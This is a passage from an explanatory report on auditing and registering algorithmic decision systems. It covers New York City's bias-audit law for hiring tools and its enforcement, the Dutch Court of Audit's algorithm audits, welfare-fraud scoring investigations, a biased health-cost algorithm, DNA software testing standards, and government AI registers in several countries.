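In this invented example, Employer A can post a ratio of 0.96 although its own ratio is 0.60. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in its audit. They also found results for HireVue tools that appeared in reports from several employers, including JetBlue and Pfizer, and probably came from the same analysis.

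Another 16% of the reports used test data, which the rules allow when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. The summary must explain how the auditor obtained the test data, but the rules do not require the data to resemble real applicants. In one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Such an audit cannot show anything about the tool, because random scores will differ little between groups whatever the tool does. In another case, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

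Even a correct ratio can be misread. The auditors of HackerRank, which sells tests for programmers, examined a tool that detects plagiarism. Being selected by this tool means being flagged for possible plagiarism, so a group with a high selection rate is worse off.

Auditors and providers have nevertheless drawn broad conclusions from the results. One provider wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not show how many applicants were in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", including some for which most applicants' sex or race was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. The law sets no pass mark, but an applicant who reads that a tool has passed may think the city has approved it.

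### Why a missing audit proves little

About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search 391 employers' websites as job seekers would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. By September 2024, a public tracker listed 25 companies that had posted reports, two of which had since removed them, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of them use software to manage applications.

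These figures suggest that many employers were breaking the law, but they do not prove it. An employer without a published audit might not be using a covered tool. It may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or sent its notice by email. It may also be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell whether the employer has complied. Researchers can count the employers that published an audit, but they don't know how many were required to.

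This is mainly because the employer, as in Colorado and California, is usually the first to judge how much it relies on the tool. If two employers buy the same ranking software, one may need an audit because the ranking counts most in its decisions, while the other needs none because it says its recruiters give more weight to experience. Applicants have no formal way to challenge the second employer's view of its own process.

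Employers also have reasons not to publish audit results. A published ratio below 0.8 may help a rejected applicant sue, and complying with the city's law does not protect employers from federal discrimination claims. Damages could greatly exceed the city's fines. Employers with poor results therefore have more reason to keep them private than employers with good results, so the published ratios may be better than those of hiring software in general.

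### How the city enforced the law

Applicants can complain to the department, but few have. In September 2024, a spokesperson told Columbia News Service that the department had received no complaints. In June 2025, its commissioner told the City Council that it had still not received a significant number (Mayuga (2025), *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She also said that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She described its approach as "education-first".

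In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the review found enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff had tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's information line, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Their account is more detailed than DLA Piper's, but it appeared on the blog of DCI, which conducts audits under the law and has an interest in how the city checks them.

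The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying. Some people who tried to complain may have failed to reach the department, and many others would not have known they had anything to complain about.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way employers posted the results. Nobody had fully investigated these potential violations, and some companies may have had more than one. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the department's reviews were superficial. In those reviews, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

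Researchers had already identified the 32 companies as having published audits, so the review covered employers that had at least tried to comply and left out those that had published nothing. Wright and colleagues had thought that the department lacked the power to investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's staff concluded that it had this power but rarely used it.

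The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to clarify its instructions for complaints, track each complaint, consult the technology office, and check whether employers renew their audits every year. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found.

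The city's leadership has since changed. Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff, and that it has a new Research and Analytics Division for complex investigations. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws.

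These changes address the lack of resources the previous commissioner described. It is less certain how much of the new capacity will go to bias audits, because Levine has also prioritised personalised pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect the city's own employees, but leaves Local Law 144 unchanged.

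### Proposed repairs

Better enforcement would not correct every fault, because some of the weakest audits may have been lawful. Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future laws, mostly about what legislators and auditors should do, while the Comptroller's recommendations concern the department. The table lists the main proposals from both and the fault each one addresses.

| Origin of the fault | Fault | Proposed repair |
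|---|---|---|
| Law | Audits are scattered, and employers overwrite old ones | Employers send audits to the regulator, which publishes them in one place and keeps old versions |
| Law | Audits cover only sex, race and ethnicity | Add characteristics such as age, disability and pregnancy |
| Law | The scoring rate ignores the employer's threshold | Report differences across the whole range of scores |
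| Law | Pooled data can hide one employer's results | Explain whose data the audit contains and how the auditor combined it |
| Law and auditors | Ratios ignore applicants whose group is unknown | Publish the possible range of each ratio and the selection rate of unknown applicants |
| Auditors | Auditors declare that tools have passed without a common standard | Publish guidelines for reaching a verdict |
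| Enforcement | Complaints do not reach the department | Give clear instructions, train staff and track complaints |
| Enforcement | Reviews miss possible violations | Use the workbook and technical help, interview employers and ask for demonstrations |

Several of these changes would take little effort. Auditors can calculate the range for missing data from numbers they already have, and a central collection would have saved the researchers much of their search. Examining more characteristics would be harder because employers would have to ask applicants about matters such as disability. Many applicants may prefer not to disclose these, so even more data could be missing. Auditors have also struggled to obtain the data they already need, and Gerchick and colleagues recommend giving them greater access to the systems themselves.

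They also recommend that employers register a compliant audit with the regulator before they use a tool. The regulator could then check the audit without waiting for a complaint. But an employer that considers its tool outside the law would not register it, so this requirement depends on a legal definition that employers can't avoid by describing their hiring process differently. The law could cover every tool that scores or ranks applicants, whatever weight recruiters give to the result. More employers would then have to pay for audits, including some whose recruiters rarely look at the score.

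A legislature could also make the employer investigate any ratio below 0.8 and either justify the tool or change it. This would give the audit a consequence without treating every low ratio as discrimination. It would also give employers another reason to claim that the law does not cover them, so it would work better with a wider definition of what the law covers.

Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in employment decisions if it has a discriminatory effect, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). They must also tell employees about the AI, but they do not have to audit it annually. Connecticut's new law, which draws on New York's, will require notices instead of audits from October 2027. Courts there may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases. This will give employers some reason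 to test their software, but applicants may not see the results unless one of them sues.

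## Audits and investigations of how a system works

An impact ratio can show that a tool selects people from one group at a lower rate, but not why, or whether it selects the right people. To find out, an auditor has to examine how the system works. Audit offices, researchers, journalists and expert witnesses have done this, with very different amounts of access.

### Four levels of access

An auditor can test a system without the deployer's help by sending it inputs and comparing the outputs. *Data Patching* (Rahman, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) traces this method to civil rights studies of housing and employment, in which researchers compared how landlords or employers treated similar applicants of different races. An auditor could submit the same résumé to a ranking tool under a man's name and a woman's name, and attribute any difference in rank to the name.

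In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran photographs of 1,270 people through three companies' software for classifying faces by sex. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. They could not establish the cause of the gap from outside. The method also works only on systems that outsiders can use. A researcher can't, for example, send hundreds of invented benefit claims to a welfare office.

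The other levels of access depend on records that the deployer or provider holds.

| Access | What an auditor can find out | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries from outside | Whether changing one input changes the output | How the system treats the real population, and why |
| Outcome data | Selection rates and, with suitable samples, error rates for real people | Which inputs caused a difference, and what staff did |
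| Case files | Whether a flag was justified and how staff used it | How the model calculated the score, and errors in cases nobody examined |
| Code and training data | What the system predicts, which inputs matter, and whether past decisions skewed the data | How staff use the score |

A higher level does not automatically include the lower ones. An auditor who has only the code can calculate an imagined claimant's score, but not how many real claimants the office wrongly suspected. At any level, the audited organisation may present a system that differs from the one it uses.

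### The steps of an audit: nine Dutch government algorithms

According to Rahman and colleagues, an audit needs an object to examine, a way to observe it, a standard to judge it by, and someone accountable who can respond. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines central government on parliament's behalf, had to arrange all four when it audited nine government algorithms in 2022.

The Dutch government had no basic requirements for algorithms, so the Netherlands Court of Audit wrote its own audit framework in 2021 in consultation with many government organisations, according to the Court's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). The framework covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT management, and includes ethical questions under all four themes.

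The auditors then looked for algorithms in current use, from different fields and of different types, that carried a high risk or had a large effect on people. Auditing only current systems can miss the ones that did the most damage. Two of the auditors' original choices were no longer in use. One was a model for selecting benefit applications for manual checks, which the tax administration had stopped using in July 2020. The Dutch data protection authority had found the model's use of nationality discriminatory.

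The Netherlands Court of Audit's auditors mostly had good access, according to its full report, *Algoritmes getoetst*. They saw the models and could explain in outline how they worked. The exception was software that checks the quality of passport photographs, which the National Office for Identity Data had outsourced without clear agreements about the algorithm. The office itself did not know which variables the software used.

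The auditors tested each algorithm by answering the framework's questions and scoring the risk that remained after accounting for the organisation's safeguards. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on any of the main points.

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Central Office for Motor Vehicle Driver Testing | Helps decide whether someone is medically fit to drive | Passed |
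| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matches traffic fines to names and addresses | Passed |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checks the regularity of benefit payments | Passed |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Assesses applications for COVID-19 business support | Failed, mainly on IT management |
| Benefits department of the tax administration | Assesses applications for housing benefit | Failed, mainly on IT management |
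| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses applications for state pensions | Failed, mainly on IT management |
| Police | Forecasts where and when crime is likely | Failed on several points |
| Directorate-General for Migration | Checks whether a foreign national is already registered | Failed on several points |
| National Office for Identity Data | Checks passport photographs | Failed on several points |

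These results measure how well each organisation controlled its algorithm, not how the algorithm treated people. The Benefits department failed because it could not show that only authorised staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The auditors did not find that it had wrongly refused anyone housing benefit. Most of the organisations had never checked for bias, so the auditors could not rule it out. The three organisations that passed all used technically simple algorithms, two of which only exchanged data between organisations, so their success is little evidence of whether a complex scoring model could pass.

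An audit of controls can fail to show whether decisions were correct. In the business support scheme, the software approved low-risk applications automatically, and officials decided the rest. The agency had not analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what it granted, so neither it nor the auditors could tell whether officials had refused the right applications.

The Court reported to both houses of parliament in May 2022. It recommended clear agreements with suppliers, better IT controls, continuous checks for bias, and closer supervision of algorithms at public bodies outside the ministries.

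### What followed the Dutch audit

The state secretary for digitisation promised to tackle the faults and asked the ministries' information and privacy officers whether the six algorithms that had failed the audit could stay in use in the meantime. The officers judged the risks sufficiently under control. The identity office replied that it had already dealt with the finding about its supplier, which could no longer change the algorithm without the office's knowledge (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022).

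In its news release *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit called the reactions of the police and the migration service particularly worrying. The dispute with the police was partly about which law applied. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2022), the justice minister told the lower house of parliament that the auditors had applied the GDPR to the crime forecasts, although a separate law governs police data. She added that nobody could predict whether applying that law would have changed the result.

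The police began phasing out the forecasting software on 1 December 2025, according to the Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*. It scored squares of 125 by 125 metres, not individuals, so it was not an automated decision system as defined here. A later justice minister said its practical value was unclear and fixing its faults would take more effort than it was worth. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2026), he attributed the decision to a review that the police had started about a year and a half earlier. The 2022 audit may have helped to prompt that review, but he did not mention the audit, and the software stayed in use for three and a half years after failing it.

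The Netherlands Court of Audit continues to audit algorithms, examining three as part of each annual audit of the government, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). That is a small share of the total. For the Court's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems that they used or had used, including 167 experimental ones. The organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the systems. The auditors also saw an incentive to classify systems as low risk.

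In 2026 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined iTrechter, police software that compares data from sensors, such as number plate cameras, with profiles of criminal behaviour. Officers decide whether to follow up a match. The auditors checked 48 risks and concluded that the police at least partly controlled most of them, according to the Court's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*. For example, a prosecutor has to approve each profile, and no profile may run for longer than a year.

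But the police team did not track what its hits led to, so nobody could calculate how many hits officers followed up or how many of those stops uncovered a crime. Better access would not have helped the auditors, because the records did not exist. The police had also skipped a legally required privacy assessment. In answers to parliament, the Court added that the police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination and, for about half of the profiles examined, had not explicitly justified why they needed the personal data (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026).

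### Welfare-fraud scoring in Rotterdam, Sweden and France

Journalists and campaigners have investigated in more depth how welfare scoring treats people, usually without the deployer's cooperation. They had a different level of access in each of three countries.

In Rotterdam, Lighthouse Reports obtained the scoring model and its training data on 12,707 people the city had investigated. The model used 315 variables, including caseworkers' opinions of recipients. The journalists changed one characteristic at a time, recalculated the score, and found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise it. They could not measure the error rate among all recipients, because the data covered only people the city had chosen to investigate.

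Rotterdam had stopped using the model in 2021, two years before the journalists published these results. The city's audit office had warned that the model might be using gender and residential area, according to the Dutch magazine Compact. A member of parliament then asked about local governments' use of algorithms, but the interior minister declined to commission a national investigation, partly because municipalities were responsible for investigating their own algorithms.

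The Swedish Social Insurance Agency used machine learning to choose which parents to investigate after they claimed benefits for looking after a sick child. The agency would not disclose how the model worked, so Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* obtained outcome data from the inspectorate that supervises it. The data covered about 6,000 people investigated in 2017, roughly 1,000 of whom the agency had picked at random. The random group let the journalists estimate how common errors were without relying on the model's selections.

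Lighthouse Reports and Svenska Dagbladet reported in 2024 that a fraud-detection model used by Sweden's Social Insurance Agency disproportionately flagged women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a degree. They could not say which variables were responsible, and the data they analysed was seven years old. Sweden's data protection authority opened an inspection in 2025, and the agency took the system out of use during the inspection.

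In France, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the code of two old versions of the family benefits agency's scoring model, used between 2010 and 2018. The group had no data about real recipients, so it calculated scores for invented households. Low income, unemployment and living in a poor neighbourhood all raised the score, as did working while receiving a disability benefit. The code showed exactly how the old models treated each characteristic, but not how many families the agency had wrongly investigated. The agency withheld the newer version, arguing that fraudsters could exploit it. It continued the scoring after the old code was published, and in October 2024 fifteen organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop it.

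### A health programme that predicted cost instead of need

Sometimes a system predicts its target accurately, but the target is the wrong thing to predict. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published the best-known example in *Science* in 2019. US hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to find patients with complex needs who could be offered a programme of extra care. The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

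The researchers had the scores, insurance claims and health records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black primary care patients at a large teaching hospital. They compared patients with the same score. Among those at the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

The gap arose because the algorithm predicted costs, and care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who checked only its accuracy would have found little wrong. The researchers found the bias by comparing the scores with a measure of health.

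To estimate the disparity, the researchers simulated a selection in which the hospital replaced the healthiest white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. The share of Black patients selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%, though a repaired algorithm would not necessarily achieve the same increase. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group if the model predicted total cost and 26.7% if it predicted active chronic conditions.

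The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Working with the researchers, it found that predicting a combination of health and cost reduced the measured bias by 84%. Published selection rates might have shown that the programme admitted few Black patients, but not that changing what the system predicted would admit more.

### DNA software that met the standard

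An audit can also follow its standard and still fail to answer the main question. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, examined tests of probabilistic genotyping software, which US crime laboratories use to analyse DNA samples that often contain material from several people. The software compares two explanations of the sample and produces a likelihood ratio:

LR = probability of the DNA result if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the result if an unknown person contributed instead

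A ratio of 1,000 means the result is 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if they did not. The analyst has to estimate how many people's DNA is in the sample, and a wrong estimate can change the ratio considerably.

A laboratory has to test the software before using it in criminal cases. A US forensic standards body published a standard for these tests, ASB 018, in 2020. Jin and colleagues treat the tests as audits, although each laboratory tests software it will use itself. They found five public reports, all on a program called STRmix, and compared more than 280 pages with the standard.

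All five laboratories could pass as compliant, but none used the errors it found to specify which types of sample the software should not analyse, which was one of the standard's main purposes. The standard requires laboratories to "address" accuracy but not to define an acceptable level beforehand. The Maryland State Police laboratory concluded that the software had performed as expected, although in its tests the software wrongly linked up to 1.3% of non-contributors to a sample and missed up to 16% of true contributors.

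The Maryland and Palm Beach laboratories also tested the software by giving it the true number of contributors to each sample, which an analyst in a real case has to estimate. New York City's laboratory found that its analysts had underestimated this number in 25 of 40 five-person samples. The Maryland and Palm Beach tests therefore don't show how well the software and analyst work together, which a defendant needs to know.

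This evidence has limits. Jin and colleagues deliberately read the standard as permissively as they could, and an accreditation body might be stricter. Three of the reports predate the standard, and only Maryland claimed to follow it. The researchers expected about 100 such reports to exist, so these five may not be typical. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this kind of software, so they have both experience with it and a professional stake.

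The gaps matter because judges rely on these tests. Federal courts have excluded DNA results when a sample fell outside the range the laboratory had tested. In *United States v. Anderson*, the court counted compliance with ASB 018 and other standards in favour of admitting the evidence.

### New York City's own agencies

The New York State Comptroller has audited how New York City manages the AI its agencies use. The first audit, published in 2023, covered January 2019 to November 2022 and a sample of agencies that included the police and children's services. The auditors found that agencies had to report some of their AI annually but had no rules on how to use it.

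In a follow-up report on 27 August 2026, state auditors concluded that New York City had only partly implemented each of their three recommendations, according to Smart Cities Dive. The city had not finished its requirements for approving AI tools or its procedures for checking data quality, accuracy and bias. It also lacked a complete inventory and a formal process for public complaints, and its risk assessments were partly voluntary, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability was due by June 2026. The city had budgeted for six posts but had announced little else about the office.

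An audit of this kind can cover a whole city and show that nobody is checking the city's tools for bias, but it cannot establish whether a particular tool at children's services scored a family correctly.

### Who pays, and who may look inside

The Netherlands Court of Audit chooses which algorithms to examine and does not depend on the audited ministry for its next contract, whereas a private auditor usually depends on its client for future work. A provider that pays for an audit can choose the auditor, limit the questions and decide how to advertise the results. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution criticised HireVue in 2021 for presenting an audit it had commissioned as broader than it was. The auditor had examined only one use of the company's assessments.

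An audit can be useful even when the company being audited pays for it. In one such audit, researchers at Northeastern University inspected the source code of pymetrics, a provider of hiring games. They checked whether its software enforced the four-fifths rule as the company said, and published the terms of the audit along with their findings. Although their independence protected the findings, the audit was narrow. It did not examine whether the games predict performance at work, which a rejected applicant might consider more important.

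It can also be unclear who did the work. In Colorado, the DNA laboratory's quality director wrote that the software's developer had submitted the summary and data files for the laboratory's test. Jin and colleagues point out that ASB 018 does not clearly prohibit this. A standard could require the report to name who chose the samples, ran the software and wrote the conclusions.

Trade secrets can prevent an auditor from seeing the code at all. New York City's DNA laboratory long resisted disclosing the code of its own earlier genotyping program. After a federal judge ordered access in 2016, Nathaniel Adams, a defence expert and later one of Jin's co-authors, found that the program dropped some data from its calculations without making this clear to users. Confidential access is a reasonable compromise when a company has a real secret to protect, because the expert can inspect the code without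 publishing it. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, market surveillance authorities will be able to demand a provider's source code if documents and tests are not enough to check compliance, but they must keep it confidential. The Act does not give affected people or journalists this right.

Rahman and colleagues note that an audit may no longer apply once someone updates or reconfigures the system. The Palm Beach laboratory did not measure the precision of version 2.6.2 of STRmix separately, and relied partly on its tests of version 2.4. The French family benefits agency could answer criticism of its old code by pointing out that it had since changed the model. An audit report should therefore name the version audited, and the deployer should have to repeat the relevant tests after a significant change. Annual audits are easier to plan, but a provider may update its software several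 times between them.

### False credibility or real change

Critics of weak audits use the term "audit washing" for an audit that makes a poor system look trustworthy. They argue that a bad audit can be worse than none, because a judge or applicant who knows that nobody has tested a system may at least be suspicious of it. The genotyping study supports part of this criticism, because at least one court gave weight to a standard that laboratories can apparently meet without changing much. The study does not show that the court therefore admitted unreliable evidence. Some bias audits under New York's Local Law 144 raise the same concern.

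There is also good evidence that investigations can change systems. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the three face classification products about a year later, all had improved, and IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 34.7% to 17.0%. Dutch police stopped using software that scored individuals for future violence after journalists at Follow the Money investigated it. According to Erasmus School of Law's *Police cease using algorithm that predicts future violent behaviour*, a professor who had seen the documents told the journalists that the police had never evaluated whether the software worked.

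Some people have got money back after an investigation. Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reported a warning from the Dutch data protection authority that discriminatory algorithms were still widely used. One of its concerns was how students were selected for checks on their grants. Outside investigations found that this selection had indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background, and in November 2024 the Dutch government announced that it would repay about EUR 61 million to more than 10,000 of them.

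These successes are not a representative sample, because investigations that change nothing attract less attention. Still, in most of them the investigators chose their own question, measured what happened to people and could publish the answer. The Dutch audit of nine algorithms had an independent auditor but mostly tested controls, and the state secretary let all six algorithms that failed the audit stay in use while the organisations fixed them.

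Even a sound finding may need a body with the power to enforce it. Sweden's social insurance inspectorate concluded in 2018 that the agency's model did not treat people equally. The agency disputed the analysis and kept the model for another seven years, until the data protection authority began an inspection.

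## Public registers of systems in use

No one can audit a system without knowing that it exists, so several governments publish registers of the automated or AI systems they use. The organisation that uses a system normally writes the entry itself, so registers can leave out systems or details about them.

### How a system gets an entry

The deployer is usually the first to judge whether its system belongs in the register. According to *Netherlands* (2026), a law journal article, no Dutch act defines automated administrative decisions, and policy documents define the systems involved in different ways. For the Dutch Algorithm Register, public bodies sort their algorithms into high-risk AI systems, other algorithms with a considerable impact, and algorithms they publish for other reasons. The economic affairs ministry (Ministerie van Economische Zaken) said in a progress report that it had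 registered 2 high-risk AI systems, 10 other algorithms with a considerable impact, and 9 algorithms published for other reasons.

Staff write the register entries and sometimes describe several similar algorithms in one entry. By mid-2025 the Dutch tax administration had identified 84 algorithms with a considerable impact. It had dealt with 39 of them, which produced 35 entries, according to the Ministerie van Financiën. The number of entries is therefore only a rough guide to the number of systems.

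The form for the Dutch Algorithm Register includes fields for a system's purpose, data, legal basis, human involvement and any impact assessment. Public bodies can leave some of these blank. The entry for software that checks residents' online declarations shows "Field not filled in" under impact assessment.

The Dutch central government's audit service examined 37 register entries from ten national bodies, as reported in Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026). The administrative fields were nearly always correct, but the bodies had listed almost only advantages under "considerations". The impact assessment field was empty in two thirds of the entries, and outsiders could not follow a third of the descriptions.

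The White House budget office (OMB) gives US federal agencies more detailed instructions in its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). Agencies submit an inventory of their AI uses every year, OMB reviews it against the required fields, and the agencies then publish it. OMB encourages agencies to update their inventories between annual submissions. Agencies may withhold details that the law exempts from disclosure, but not to avoid embarrassment or hide a mistake. For "high-impact" uses in full operation, they must also answer questions about testing, staff training, monitoring and whether affected people can appeal.

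### One entry and three readers

The following entry is invented. It describes the welfare office from the logging example and uses the main Dutch fields.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Category and status | High-risk AI system, in use |
| Purpose | To find benefit applications that may contain errors |
| Considerations | Staff can concentrate on the applications most likely to contain errors |
| Human involvement | An employee looks at each labelled application before an investigation starts |
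| Data | Address and household from the population register; earlier benefits, assets and income from the office's files |
| How it works | A model calculates a score from 15 features and labels applications that score above 0.56 |
| Impact assessment | Data protection impact assessment |
| Provider | Developed by the city |
| Last change | 12 August |

A claimant, a journalist and a regulator would each find some answers in it.

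| Reader | Can answer | Cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Does the office use software on applications like mine? What kinds of data does it use? | Did the software label my application? Was my address correct? |
| Journalist | What is the threshold? Who built the model? | How many honest claimants did the office investigate? Are some groups overrepresented? |
| Regulator | Does the office say that it assessed the privacy risks? | Was the assessment adequate? How often do employees reject a label? |

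The regulator can demand the missing documents, and the journalist can use the entry to word a request for information. The entry is least useful to the claimant. The software labelled her application on 9 May, but the office last changed the entry in August. Unless she can find the earlier version, she can't be sure that the threshold was 0.56 then.

### What Canada's first register leaves out

Canada released its first federal AI register in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Dipto Das and three colleagues analysed all 409 entries from 42 institutions. They counted the answers in fixed fields, such as status and main users, and looked for recurring terms in the descriptions. They then coded the texts with a framework that covers the software's role in decisions, the organisation's procedures and its staff's discretion. Das coded the texts first, and all four researchers discussed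 and revised the coding.

Government employees were the intended users of 86.3% of the systems, and departments mostly justified the systems on grounds of efficiency. About 44% were still in development. About a fifth of the systems used personal information, and departments had not specified their data practices for about a quarter.

The 86% figure describes who operates the software, not whom it affects. For example, officers at Canada's border agency use a tool called Fuzzy Search to flag travellers and goods as high-risk, and a false match could affect a traveller. The tool draws on 28 collections of personal data, more than any other system in the register.

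The entry for Fuzzy Search contains almost nothing about how officers review its matches. A reader cannot tell whether a flag is a suggestion or leads automatically to a check. Das and colleagues found similar gaps elsewhere, with departments rarely describing how they train staff to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures. Departments were often open about uncertainty in pilots, but they presented many established systems as accurate and reliable, or did not mention errors.

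This method works well for finding what the public cannot learn from the register, but it cannot show what happens in the offices, as the researchers acknowledge. A department may train its officers thoroughly without mentioning it in the register. Some of the omissions probably reflect the design of the form, since none of the fields the study lists covers training or discretion. The US inventory has a field for training, at least for high-impact uses. The Canadian findings also depend on the interpretation of the researchers, who did not calculate how often independent coders would agree.

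The study cannot establish how many systems are missing from the register. Only 42 of more than 200 federal organisations appear in it, but some of the others may not use AI. Chinook, the tool that condenses visa files for immigration officers, is not listed under that name, so an applicant who searches for it will find nothing. The researchers could not tell whether the department had left it out or described it differently.

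### How complete the other registers are

The Dutch, British and US registers are already in use, while the EU's database is still to come.

| Register | Latest count | Mandatory? | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Algorithm Register | 1,450 entries, June 2026 | Not by statute, although ministries have promised to register their important systems | Mainly algorithms with little impact |
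| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | 136 records, August 2026 | For central departments and some associated bodies | Tools that neither significantly influence decisions nor interact with the public, and other exemptions |
| US federal inventory | 3,611 uses, reported for 2025 | Yes | Defence department, intelligence agencies, national security systems and most research |
| EU database | No high-risk entries required before December 2027 | Yes, for providers and for public authorities that use the systems | Software without AI; the public cannot see entries on policing, migration and borders |

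The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows that 513 organisations had joined the Dutch register by 5 June 2026. Amsterdam had 69 entries, but some organisations, including Maastricht, had published none.

The best-known estimate of how many Dutch systems are missing from the register comes from *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer). Organisations reported 433 AI systems to the auditors in 2024, of which only 22 (5%) were in the register. Not every system had to be registered, and only 120 were in use, so the other 411 were not necessarily overdue. But even if all 22 registered systems were in use, they would make up only 18% of those 120. The auditors relied on what the organisations reported, so the count may have missed some systems.

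The Dutch algorithm register still had large gaps in July 2025, when the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that more than half of municipalities and over three quarters of independent administrative bodies had registered nothing (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Algorithm registration in the Netherlands must improve*, 2025). Only 5% of the registered algorithms had a fundamental rights assessment. That figure is probably out of date, because the register has grown considerably since January 2025, when it had 675 entries.

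The authority asked for a legal duty to register. The government declined in a September 2025 letter from the interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). The state secretary preferred to develop common standards that auditors could check, with organisations answering to their elected councils for the results. This approach could improve the entries, but it gives claimants no right to have a missing system registered.

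Registers are particularly weak at covering purchased software. Five of the ten bodies that the audit service examined had no process for registering it, and two called it a blind spot, according to Gemeente.nu. It was not always clear whether the developer or the user should register an algorithm, and a system will be missing from the register if a city and its provider each leave the task to the other.

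The minister Murray told parliament that the requirement in Britain covers tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public (*Government Departments*, 2026). Other public bodies may publish records voluntarily (*Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*). There were 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous year (Data in Government, *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*, 2025). Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* provides the current count, combining the records of 73 public bodies in one dataset.

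The British government met its target of publishing records for all relevant tools that departments had identified by March 2025, according to the *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. The target did not cover tools that departments had overlooked or introduced later, or those of their associated public bodies.

US counts depend heavily on the reporting rules. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425 in a year, which a spokeswoman attributed to changes in reporting, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put the total increase at 105%, measured from an earlier count of 1,757, while FedScoop's 70% matches the 2024 count of 2,133 in ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. Agencies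 can also report 20 common office uses collectively, such as transcribing meetings or drafting documents.

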